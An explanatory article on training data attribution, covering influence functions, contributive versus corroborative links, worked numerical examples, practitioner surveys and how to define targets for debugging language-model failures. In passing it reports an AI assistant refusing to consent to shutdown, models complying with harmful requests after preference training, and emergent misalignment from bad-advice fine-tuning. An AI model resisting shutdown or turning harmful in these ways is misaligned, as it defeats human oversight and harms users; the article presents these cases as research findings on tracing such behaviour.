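# Tracing AI model failures and outputs to training data: data attribution for debugging and for human-AI collaboration

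## What data attribution measures

Data attribution, which many papers call training data attribution, estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a machine learning model's behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which part of the training data to trace it to, and how to measure the data's influence on the behaviour. The part of the data is usually a single example, but it can be as small as a token (a word or a fragment of one) or as large as a domain of text. Developers want attribution to find the data behind a failure and correct it. People who work with a model's outputs want to know where an output came from and whether they can rely on it.

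A language model learns from data in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce written examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call the stages after pretraining "post-training".

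The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report Anthropic released with the model in February 2026, describes a failure from reinforcement learning. Asked for the area of a triangle, the model repeatedly calculated 24 cm², wavered between 24 and 48, and finally answered 48. The correct answer is 24, but the label that set the reward during training was wrong, so the model had received more reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw this wavering on problems with wrong labels. Its researchers also traced the 48 to an internal feature that promoted that number and was already active during the problem statement, which fits a memorised answer. This evidence makes the wrong label a strong candidate for the cause. Correcting the label, retraining the model and checking whether it still answers 48 would give more direct evidence.

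Anthropic saw no such episodes in ordinary pilot use, so the user here is hypothetical. Suppose a student had received the 48 as the answer to a homework problem. The developer would want to know which training data caused the wrong answer, while the student would want to know where the answer came from and whether it is right.

### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Researchers in two fields have used "attribution" to mean different things. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed separate names. A contributive attribution links an output to training data that helped cause it. A corroborative attribution, such as a citation, links an output to a source that supports its content, whether or not the model was trained on that source.

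Their running example is a model that answers "3,475 kilometers" when someone asks for the diameter of the moon. An astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, even if no model has ever trained on the page. A test for corroboration can demand the same words, accept a paraphrase, or require only that the answer follows logically from the source. Corroboration doesn't depend on the model, so the page would support the same answer from a different model equally well. Contributive attribution has to start from one model and its training data, and it compares that model with the one that the same training would have produced without the source.

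A source can contribute to a model's output without corroborating anything. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the pretraining text that influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. That passage may well help to explain the refusal, but it is not evidence for any claim it contains. For a much smaller model, with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue and had little to do with its subject.

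In the triangle example, a student could learn from a geometry textbook that the area is 24, but the textbook would not help the developer find out why the model answered 48. The faulty training item would help the developer a great deal, but showing it to the student could do harm. Corroboration is only as reliable as the collection of sources it comes from, and this item pairs the problem with the answer 48, so it corroborates the mistake by the word-for-word test.

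Worledge and colleagues argue that each job needs both kinds of link. If a developer removes an influential example that is unrelated in meaning to the bad output, the output's meaning may not change, so relevance matters as well as influence. For users, they cite studies of AI-assisted programming in which participants wanted to know how the model had arrived at its code and whether the code was correct. The two jobs differ in how complete, precise and repeatable the links must be.

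### The leave-one-out effect

The counterfactual behind contributive attribution has a standard form. Train the model on all the data and measure the behaviour. Then train it again without one example and measure once more. The difference is the leave-one-out effect of that example:

leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ̂)

Here z is the example, θ̂ (theta-hat) stands for the parameters produced by training on all the data, θ₋z for the parameters produced by training without z, and f for the target behaviour, the measurable quantity whose causes a developer wants to trace. For language models, f is most often the loss on some response. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response, so an unlikely response has a high loss. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows f to be any differentiable function of the parameters, meaning one that changes smoothly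 as they change, which includes the loss summed over a set of test questions.

In the triangle case, f could be the loss on the answer "48". If the model learned that answer from the wrongly labelled problem, training without the problem should make "48" less likely and increase its loss, so the leave-one-out effect would be positive.

This definition is clear but hard to use, because measuring the effect directly requires retraining the model once for every example in the data, which is impractical for a large model. The definition is also ambiguous. Neural network training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this. The first averages over many runs both with and without the example, which describes the example's effect on models trained in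 this manner. The second holds fixed the model that failed and averages only over the retrained ones. A developer with a particular faulty model presumably cares about the second quantity.

### From retraining to a formula

An influence function uses derivatives to approximate the leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning. The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian, written H, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records curvature, or how quickly the slopes of that loss change as the parameters move. If the average loss is shaped like a bowl, the Hessian is larger when the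 bowl is narrow and steep-sided than when it is shallow.

Start by giving the example z a little extra weight ε (epsilon) in training. The parameters now minimise

average loss over the n examples + ε · L(z, θ)

Each example already has a weight of 1/n, so setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n removes z.

Next, see how the fitted parameters move. Before the change they sat at the bottom of the bowl, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight tilts the bowl by ε∇L(z, θ̂), and the lowest point slides away by some small amount Δ (delta). After a slide of Δ, the average loss has a slope of about HΔ. The new lowest point lies where this slope cancels the tilt:

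HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The extra weight on z also changes the bowl's curvature slightly, but this step drops that term, so the formula uses the old curvature. For a very small ε, the omission makes no difference.

Finally, see how the target behaviour moves. A small shift Δ in the parameters changes f by about its own gradient times Δ. Putting in ε = −1/n for removal gives

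f(θ₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. That number, usually without the factor 1/n, is the influence score of z.

An example scores high when its gradient lines up with the target's gradient, after the inverse Hessian has adjusted for curvature. Koh and Liang describe this adjustment as the resistance of the other training data. Removing one example can change the model much more in directions where the other examples only weakly constrain the parameters. They tested the adjustment on a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. With the Hessian, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

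The meaning of a score's sign differs between papers. Koh and Liang score the effect of adding weight to a training example, so Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, read a positive score as harmful because more weight on the example raises the test loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, score the effect of removing the example, so a positive score means it is helpful. When the target is the loss on a bad answer, the example that taught the model that answer lowers the loss, so it appears at the "helpful" end of the ranking.

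The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that the estimates should align well with retraining when both conditions hold, as in regularised logistic regression. Neural networks usually violate both conditions, and the paper reports that the match is often poor for them.

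### A worked example

The formula is an approximation even when every condition holds. A model that fits one number θ to the four points 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how it errs. The loss on a point x is (θ − x)²/2, which has gradient θ − x and Hessian 1. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

Removing the 10 leaves points with a mean of 2, so the actual change in θ is −2. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the estimated change in θ is a quarter of that, −1.5. If the target behaviour is the loss on a test point at 2, that loss is (4 − 2)²/2 = 2 when θ = 4 and zero when θ = 2, so the actual change in the loss is −2. The slope of the test loss at θ = 4 is 2, so the estimated change is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The same calculations give the table's values for the other points.

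| Point removed | Change in mean, estimated | Change in mean, real | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

In every row, the estimated change in the mean is three quarters of the actual change because the derivation dropped a term. Removing one of the four points also removes a quarter of the curvature, but the estimate still uses the full curvature. Dividing the estimate of −1.5 by 0.75 corrects for this and gives the actual change, −2.

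The test loss adds a different kind of error. Its slope shrinks from 2 to 0 as the mean approaches the test point, but the estimate follows a straight line at the starting slope. That line ends at a loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared distance. For the 10, the formula therefore underestimates how far the model moves but overestimates how much that move changes the loss.

This is partly a problem for finding harmful examples. The estimate ranks them correctly from most harmful to most helpful, so a developer deciding what to remove first would rightly pick the 10. But it gets the sizes of the effects wrong, because it shows removing the 10 as having twice the effect of removing the 1, when removing the 1 actually has the larger effect.

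For a mean of n points, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the real change, so the shortfall shrinks as n grows. The error can still be large in a big dataset, because it depends on how much of the curvature the removed data supplied. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) makes this point about groups of examples, whose removal can shift the parameters so far that a first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. Adding second-order terms brought the paper's estimates for linear models closer to the real effects. Models with very many parameters have a similar problem with single examples, because only a handful of examples may determine the parameters in some direction. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds the standard formula comparatively inaccurate for such models and offers a rescaled version that is more accurate.

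### Debugging as the original motive

Statisticians used influence calculations in the 1970s and 1980s to examine small regressions; one well-known paper from 1980 used 24 data points. Koh and Liang wanted to explain the predictions of modern classifiers, and they argued for the method largely by its use in debugging. They first compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86, though the network had only 2,616 parameters.

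Koh and Liang then planted a fault in a dataset of some 20,000 diabetic patients, which they used to train a model to predict who would return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang found the problem by computing influence scores for one misclassified child, since the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times higher than the next most influential patients.

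In another test, they flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam dataset and asked how quickly a human checker could find the flipped labels. Checking emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss repaired the dataset faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest training loss.

These cases were favourable because the researchers had caused the problems themselves and so knew what was wrong, and because both models were logistic regressions, for which the theory holds. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients of one hospital. Six years later, Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models of 52 billion parameters, using approximations that make the Hessian manageable. They studied only pretraining and left fine-tuning to later work.

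### A changed loss and a changed answer

A spam filter gives one of two labels, so a developer who sees the loss on an email fall has a fair idea of what that means. A language model produces text, and its loss can change without changing what the text says. Suppose the model in the triangle problem gives "48" a probability of 0.9 and "24" a probability of 0.1, and always outputs the likelier answer. Removing some training example lowers the probability of "48" to 0.6. The loss on "48" rises by about 0.41, which is a large effect, but the student still reads 48. If the probability had instead dropped from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss would have risen by only 0.04, but the output would have changed to 24, the correct answer.

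Worledge and colleagues therefore separate a source's contribution to the loss from its contribution to the output. In the moon example, suppose a model trained without some source answered "3,475,000 meters". The loss on the original answer might differ considerably, but the new answer makes the same claim in different words, so by the output standard the source did not contribute. If the retrained model had instead answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", it would not have made the original claim, so the source would count as contributing. They recommended the output standard as a direction for research because the methods available in 2023 measured contribution to the loss.

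That preference is practical, because the influence function needs a gradient and a loss has one. The meaning of an answer changes in jumps, so it has no usable gradient. A developer can choose a target that tracks the meaning more closely than the raw loss does, but must still retrain the model and read the new output to learn whether the answer changes. With pretraining data, even the loss may hardly change. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence on typical outputs was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few, and Worledge and colleagues doubted that removing a single source from such a large corpus would noticeably change the loss, let alone the output.

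## Which properties each job needs

The developer tracing the wrong "48" and the student who received it would judge a list of sources differently. The developer wants every faulty training item and can put up with some that aren't faulty, while the student has time for only one or two sources, so those need to be good. To set out such differences systematically, Worledge and colleagues defined five properties that matter for attributions and marked which of them each use calls for.

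### Five properties and their measures

Correctness means that the links are real. Judging it requires a trusted check. For a contributive link, this could be retraining the model without the source, and for a citation, it is usually a person reading it. Two measures of correctness are attribution precision, the share of returned links that pass the check, and coverage, the share of statements in an output that have at least one valid link.

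For a single statement, attribution recall is the share of the truly responsible sources that the method returns. It is easy to confuse with coverage, and some research on citations calls coverage "recall". If an answer contains five statements and a method finds one valid source for each, coverage is complete. But if forty training examples contributed to each statement, recall is only 2.5%.

Relevance lets users rank valid sources by their own standard. Someone writing a report may prefer primary sources, and someone checking facts may prefer trustworthy ones. Relevance is measured as the share of returned sources that reach a chosen threshold on the user's standard, so the same list can score differently for different users.

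A method is consistent if repeated runs, or very similar queries, return similar sets of sources. Worledge and colleagues suggested measuring the distance between the sets, and noted in 2023 that nobody had yet done so directly. Efficiency is the time and memory a method uses for preparation and for each query.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 faulty examples in a training set cause a failure, and an attribution method returns 100 examples, 80 of which are faulty. Its precision is 80/100, or 80%, and its recall is 80/200, or 40%. A developer who deletes the whole list loses 20 sound examples and leaves 120 faulty ones in place. No list of 100 can have a recall above 50%. A list of 400 that contained 180 of the faulty examples would raise recall to 90%, but precision would fall to 45%.

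Now the developer trains the model again on the same data and repeats the attribution. The new list also has 100 examples, 60 of which were on the old one. Together the lists hold 140 distinct examples, so their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items, is 60/140, or about 0.43. It runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency as the average Jaccard similarity over pairs of training runs.

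Overlap is a poor measure of whether a list is right. The new list could have held 80 faulty examples and 20 sound ones, none of them on the old list. The overlap would be zero, but precision and recall would be unchanged, and the two lists together would contain 160 of the 200 faulty examples. A method that returned the same 100 harmless examples every time would have a perfect overlap of 1. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) makes the related point that two methods can each give reproducible rankings and still disagree about which data mattered.

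In a real failure, nobody knows how many training examples are faulty, so nobody can compute recall. Researchers get around this by planting faulty examples themselves. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, and trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on the result. The fifth of the data that their method ranked highest contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, against 44% for LESS, an existing method that compares gradients. But a fifth of the data is over 200 examples, so even in the better list, only about one example in seven was planted.

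Invented facts serve the same purpose. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned models on entirely fictitious knowledge, so the documents that taught it were known. Attribution got worse when the data contained redundant or distracting documents. *DataDignity* (2026) reports Recall@10, the share of true sources that appear among a method's first ten results. A method trained for the task raised the average from 37.3% to 52.2%, but still missed nearly half of the true sources.

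### What the two jobs call for

Worledge and colleagues gave these marks to debugging and to human-AI collaboration, in which a person uses a model's suggestions.

| Property | A way to measure it | Debugging | Human-AI collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of returned links that are valid | Needed | Needed |
| Attribution recall | Share of responsible sources that the method returns | Needed | Needed |
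| Efficiency | Time and memory | Needed | Needed |
| Consistency | Distance between the results of repeated runs | Not marked | Needed |
| Relevance | Share of returned sources above a chosen threshold | Not marked | Needed |

They considered correctness and efficiency important for every use. Debugging also needs recall, because a developer cleaning the data has to find every source of the fault. In the example above, the 120 faulty examples left in the data might well cause the failure to persist. They added that fine-tuning may be the most practical setting for this work, since developers can realistically repeat it.

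Of the eight uses Worledge and colleagues considered, they marked all five properties only for human-AI collaboration, where they said that all the properties "may be important". They argued specifically only for consistency: if people record how they reached a decision with a model's help, they should be able to get the same sources again later. They also marked consistency for paying authors whose work contributed to an output, since an unstable ranking would mean paying different people each time. They gave no explicit reason for leaving it out of debugging.

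The researchers assigned these marks by judgement and did not test whether higher recall helps developers repair more failures, or whether more consistent sources help users make better decisions.

### Must the data resemble the failure?

Relevance is not marked as a property that debugging needs, even though Worledge and colleagues insist in the text of the paper that the flagged data should relate in meaning to the bad output. This seems to be because they class debugging among the uses that need both contributive and corroborative links, and they expect the corroborative links to provide the relation in meaning.

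On this view, a developer who is tracing a false claim should check which of the influential examples support it, since removing an unrelated one may leave the claim as it was. This is a sensible way to order the examples for reading, but a riskier way to filter them, because data can cause a behaviour without resembling it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examines how small language models learn grammar. For each grammatical pattern, the researchers took the 60,000 most influential sentences (about 2.5% of the corpus) that their filter had not identified as containing the pattern. Sindlinger and colleagues, who summarise the results for 15 patterns, report that removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

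This result concerns grammar rather than meaning, so it doesn't refute Worledge and colleagues. But Sindlinger and colleagues tested factual knowledge as well as grammar, also in fairly small models, and they too found that influential examples do not always contain the property in question. A developer who discarded every example that looked unrelated could therefore lose some of the real causes, which would lower recall. A developer could also mistake resemblance for cause, because, as *DataDignity* warns, a document very similar to an answer did not necessarily supply the crucial fact.

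### What practitioners asked for

Worledge and colleagues reasoned about which properties each use should need. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues instead asked people who work with machine learning what they wanted, in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024). In 2023 they interviewed ten people in fields such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. Six developed models and four used them, and none was familiar with data attribution.

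The users mostly took little interest in training data. Two who worked with chatbots in human resources did not know what data the chatbots had learned from, and thought it hardly mattered because they couldn't change it. A doctor was curious, but called looking into the data a luxury that takes time. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same interviews, puts more weight on what users might still want from training data. When the interviewers raised the idea, chatbot users were interested in examples that added information or helped them ask better questions. The doctor wanted to see similar cases to judge how far to trust a prediction.

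Trust was the users' main difficulty. One user asked a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects and couldn't tell whether its replies were right. That person needs a source that supports or contradicts the reply, and it hardly matters whether the model trained on that source. The programmers whom Worledge and colleagues cite did want to know how a model had arrived at its code, but in this respect programmers may be more like model developers than like a busy doctor.

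The developers mostly used standard model designs and put their effort into curating the data. They traced many faults to missing entries, wrong labels, or training data that differed from the data the model was used on. One developer doubted that finding a single example in a large dataset would be informative, and wanted to see relevant data at a "collection level".

### A survey with a mock debugging tool

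The researchers then surveyed 31 people with experience developing models in the summer of 2024. Each person worked through two imaginary debugging scenarios, one about an app that had misidentified a bird and the other about an app that had misclassified a loan applicant. A mock tool showed each error beside the training examples most relevant to it.

Respondents could choose to see between one and ten examples. They could also choose whether the tool judged an example's relevance by the effect of removing it, changing its label, or upweighting it (giving it ten times its normal weight in training), and whether it measured that effect by the loss or by one of the model's probabilities. They then submitted the setting they found most useful.

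No respondent chose to see only one example. About 64% of the submitted settings had ten, the maximum on offer, and 16% had five, the next most common number. Respondents said that seeing several examples gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their ideas about it, though they also wanted the number to stay manageable.

Upweighting made up 39% of the choices, removal 38% and relabelling 23%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Respondents tended to pick the action that suited their guess about the cause. Those who suspected wrong labels wanted to correct or remove them, and those who thought the model had neglected certain features wanted to upweight the examples that showed them. This is a problem for attribution research, because the leave-one-out effect describes only the effect of removing a single example.

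The tool may have encouraged respondents to choose ten examples. It used results from actual retraining to show how each setting would change the model, and some respondents tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest improvement. Acting on ten examples will often change a model more than acting on one, even if the developer learns nothing more from reading ten.

Respondents often blamed missing data. They suspected that a class had too few examples or too little variety, and wanted to collect more. Nguyen and colleagues counted 26 mentions of this need, 11 of the effect of removing a group, and none of the effect of removing one example. The tool had no option for collecting data, and upweighting served as a substitute.

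Attribution can rank only the examples in the training data, but the ranking can suggest that others are missing, as it did with the four remaining children in Koh and Liang's hospital data. The right repair would have been to restore the missing children. Deleting those four would have left the model with no children to learn from.

Respondents also wanted reliable results. For some, this meant that a group should be large enough for its score to be meaningful, and for others that it should be small enough that removing it would not change the model's overall reasoning. Consistency, in the sense that repeated runs return the same examples, is a slightly different property. A developer of self-driving systems had raised a concern closer to this in the interviews, complaining that the same model can give different results when trained several times on the same data.

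These findings all come from small convenience samples, recruited through the researchers' contacts, referrals and social media. The scenarios used an image classifier and a simple model of tabular data, so the answers might be different for language models. The survey recorded what people preferred in an unfamiliar tool, but not whether anyone debugged better with it. Measuring that would take experiments on human performance.

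### From single examples to groups

The developers' preference for groups makes statistical sense, because random variation between training runs often hides the effect of removing one example (*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, 2024). Combining scores can help a little. *From Behavior to Provenance* studied models pretrained on synthetic tables and added up the scores of all the training tasks that came from the same generating mechanism. This raised the measure of stability from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence scores, but only from 0.70 to 0.72 for a method based on similarity between the model's internal representations.

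A list of ten examples is a poor basis for cleaning a dataset. If 200 examples are faulty, even a perfect list of ten has a recall of only 5%. Ten examples may be enough for a developer to recognise the problem if most of them are truly responsible, so precision matters most at that stage. Recall becomes important when the developer decides what to delete or correct, and by then searching for the pattern may find the remaining examples more easily than the original ranking would.

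### Does debugging need consistency?

Worledge and colleagues did not mark consistency as a property that debugging needs, while Panda and colleagues consider it essential. Much of the disagreement depends on which model the developer is asking about.

Panda and colleagues consider a developer who examines one training run and applies the fix to the next. If an example looks critical in one run and irrelevant in another, deleting it may not help. They describe two harmful examples, A and B. Removing A raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing B raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but a developer who can retrain only once should delete A, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should delete B.

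They therefore define influence by a statistical test. If you trained many models with the suspect data and many without it, you could record each model's loss on the bad output. The easier it is to tell the two sets of losses apart, the more influential the data. They argue that when training consists of many small steps, a single number can express how easy it is to tell them apart, namely the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations.

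Other researchers also account for the randomness of training in their definitions. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, want attribution to predict how the data affects the spread of outputs across training runs, since an example can change that spread without changing the average. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, advise trusting an attribution only when the example's influence is consistent across runs. They found few such cases, though they studied only image classifiers trained on 500 images or fewer.

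Consistency across training runs may be unnecessary when a developer is debugging one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) argue in *MAGIC* that people often want to know how a specific model would have behaved with different data. They hold the starting parameters and data order constant so that only a change to the data can change the model, which gives the question a single right answer. They tested their method by deleting random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. A developer who retrains under the same conditions can use such a prediction even if a different run would have flagged other examples. But the test used random deletions, and predicting the loss well does not guarantee that retraining will fix the model's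 answer.

Neither side has shown directly how much consistency matters to the success of a repair. The closest evidence, from Panda and colleagues, is mixed. In the test on Llama, their method's scores varied less over three training runs than those of LESS, and the method found more of the planted instructions. But on handwritten digits with a fifth of the labels wrong, its recall was almost the same as that of TracIn, an older gradient method they had found inconsistent.

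Debugging usually involves both kinds of question, because one particular model failed but its replacement will often come from a new run, perhaps on data that has changed in other ways too. An attribution for the failed model alone can help explain what went wrong. If the developer is deleting data from a collection that future models will also use, the deletion should still help models trained from a new random start. It can do so even if the list of examples changes between runs. In the case of the 200 faulty examples, two runs could return entirely different lists with 80 faulty examples on each, and the developer would have good reason to check both.

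## Stating the failure so that it can be traced

Every influence score is computed for a target behaviour, but people who report failures rarely specify one. If a student reports that the model got a triangle problem wrong, the developer could ask why it prefers 48 to 24 on this problem or why it is poor at geometry in general, and the two questions lead to different training data. To define the target, the developer reproduces the failure, gathers similar ones, works out which training stage could have caused it, and chooses a quantity to differentiate or search on.

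### Pinning down the failure

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single bad answer may be a fluke. Asking the same question many times shows how often the failure occurs, and small changes to the prompt show what it depends on. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri found that the open model OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests when the prompt also said how to write the answer, such as with a 50-word limit, but refused them without that instruction. If they had defined the failure to cover harmful requests in general, they would have mixed these prompts with many that the model handled properly.

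Several failures make a better target than one, because each answer includes details unrelated to the fault. It also helps to leave some failures out of the target and use them for testing. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad advice about cars, careers or education. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too, a problem called emergent misalignment. The team normally defined this behaviour with 44 questions, but a target built from half of them worked just as well when they tested the retrained models on all 44. This suggests that the target described the behaviour and not just the particular questions.

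The developer must also decide which part of the output to trace. Worledge and colleagues call this part the attributable unit. In the triangle case, the loss on the whole response would mostly reflect the model's wavering, so a developer who cares about the wrong answer should trace only the final number.

### Choosing the training stage

Developers often save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. Running the failing prompts through each checkpoint shows where the failure first appears. OLMo 2 7B still refused the harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning but complied after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. This narrowed the search to about 378,000 pairs. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on two other preference datasets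 also made models less robust to certain harmful requests, while improving general performance.

Comparing checkpoints can mislead when the earlier model cannot yet hold a conversation, because its rambling answers may hide a behavior it already has. It is fairer to give the earlier model the opening of a failing response and see whether it continues in the same way.

Fine-tuning data is usually the most practical place to start because, as Worledge and colleagues noted, developers can realistically repeat that stage. Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples at a time and retrained twelve times for each filtering experiment, which would be infeasible for a pretraining run. They also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so they needed gradients for those parameters alone. Sometimes the cause is in the fine-tuning data. *Where do LLM values come from* cites a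 2025 case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had led Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. But fine-tuning can also bring out something the model learned in pretraining, and then the fine-tuning data is only part of the explanation.

Failures from reinforcement learning are harder to trace, because a faulty label affects the model only through the answers that the model happened to produce. *GradAlign* (2026) describes influence methods as largely untested in reinforcement learning, with most earlier research covering supervised fine-tuning or the data for reward models, which score responses. To trace the wrong "48", a developer might do better to search the training problems for similar triangles and check their labels by hand.

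### Four quantities to trace

Once the developer has the failures and a stage to search, they can choose f in four main ways. In the table, L is the loss on an output, w is a weight that depends on a judge's score, and v · a measures how strongly a concept is present inside the model. The minus sign in the last row ensures that a positive score marks an example that promotes the failure, as it does in the other rows.

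| Target | Quantity f | What it isolates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | L(bad) | Whatever makes this exact text likely | The bad output |
| Contrast | L(bad) − L(corrected) | Whatever makes the model prefer the bad output to the corrected one | A corrected version of each output |
| Judge-weighted | Sum of w × L(output) over many outputs | Whatever separates outputs with bad scores from outputs with good ones | Varied outputs and a reliable judge |
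| Concept direction | −v · a | Whatever strengthens the concept inside the model | A direction that tracks the trait |

### One bad summary, two targets

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, planted errors in the training data of a model that summarises news. For example, they paired an article about England's footballers with a summary that began "China have reached the quarter-finals". Suppose the trained model makes the same mistake with a new match report. The corrected summary differs from the model's only in the team's name.

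The loss on a summary is the sum of the losses on its words, so an influence score also splits into a part for the team name and a part for everything else. The plain score adds the "China" part to the rest. The contrast subtracts the score for the corrected summary from the plain score, so the rest cancels out. The numbers below are invented.

| Training example | "China" | "England" | Rest of summary | Plain loss | Contrast |
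|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct summary of an England football match | −1 | +2 | +8 | +7 | −3 |
| Summary of English political news that wrongly names China | +4 | −2 | +1 | +5 | +6 |
| Correct summary of news about China | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The plain loss ranks the football match first, although its summary is correct. The score is calculated correctly, because that example helped teach the model to write sentences of this kind, and removing it would make the bad summary less likely. But removing it would also make the corrected summary less likely, so the model would probably still write "China". The contrast ranks the faulty example first and the football match last.

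In a real model, the rest of the summary cancels only approximately, because the model predicts the later words after a different name. The contrast also gives some credit to the correct summary about China just because it contains the name. Similarly, when Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts that link two names, such as Paris and France, two thirds of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained only one of the names.

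A contrast also shows which of two answers is likelier. In the triangle problem, the plain loss could rise a long way without changing the answer. L(48) − L(24) is the logarithm of the ratio of 24's probability to 48's, so it passes zero exactly when 24 becomes the likelier answer. If 48's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and 24 has the rest, the contrast rises from about −2.2 to −0.4, and 48 is still likelier.

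Shared format can distort attribution with the plain loss as much as shared topic can. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false and a choice of four letters. They then compared loss gradients by cosine similarity, corrected for noise, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same kind of answer, and about 0 for the same questions with different kinds of answer. Single-letter answers were also 3.7 times as common in the data LESS selected for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the pool it selected from. These experiments cover only English question answering and methods that leave out the Hessian, but they give a good reason to distrust a list of examples that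 resemble the failure only in format.

Contrasting the bad output with a corrected one removes this problem only if both have the same format. If a developer compares the model's long, wavering response with a concise textbook solution, the contrast also captures differences in length and tone, and the ranking may return examples of wavering. Ladhak and colleagues therefore corrected each bad output with as few edits as possible.

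### Contrastive error attribution and what followed

Ladhak and colleagues needed the contrast because they studied text generation, while most earlier influence research had studied classifiers. When a classifier has only two labels, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely, so a contrast adds nothing. But when a bad sentence becomes less likely, a model that generates text can replace it with another bad one.

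Their method does not use the influence formula. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for a few steps on the bad outputs and the other on the corrected ones. It then measures the loss of every training example z under both copies:

suspicion of z = L(z, corrected copy) − L(z, bad copy)

An example is suspect if correcting the errors makes that example harder to predict. Finally, a separate classifier learns to tell the 500 most suspect examples from the 500 least suspect, and its scores replace the original scores.

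The researchers planted four kinds of name swap, each in about 1% or less of the training summaries, and gave the method five failures of each kind. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if precision stays high as recall rises. The method averaged 93%, against 13% for BM25 (a standard keyword-search ranking) and 3% for the gradient method TracIn. On the swap of London for Belfast, the full method scored 96%. It scored 86% without the classifier and 18% without either the classifier or the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2% to 87%, so most of the gain came from a better target rather than the new way of computing influence.

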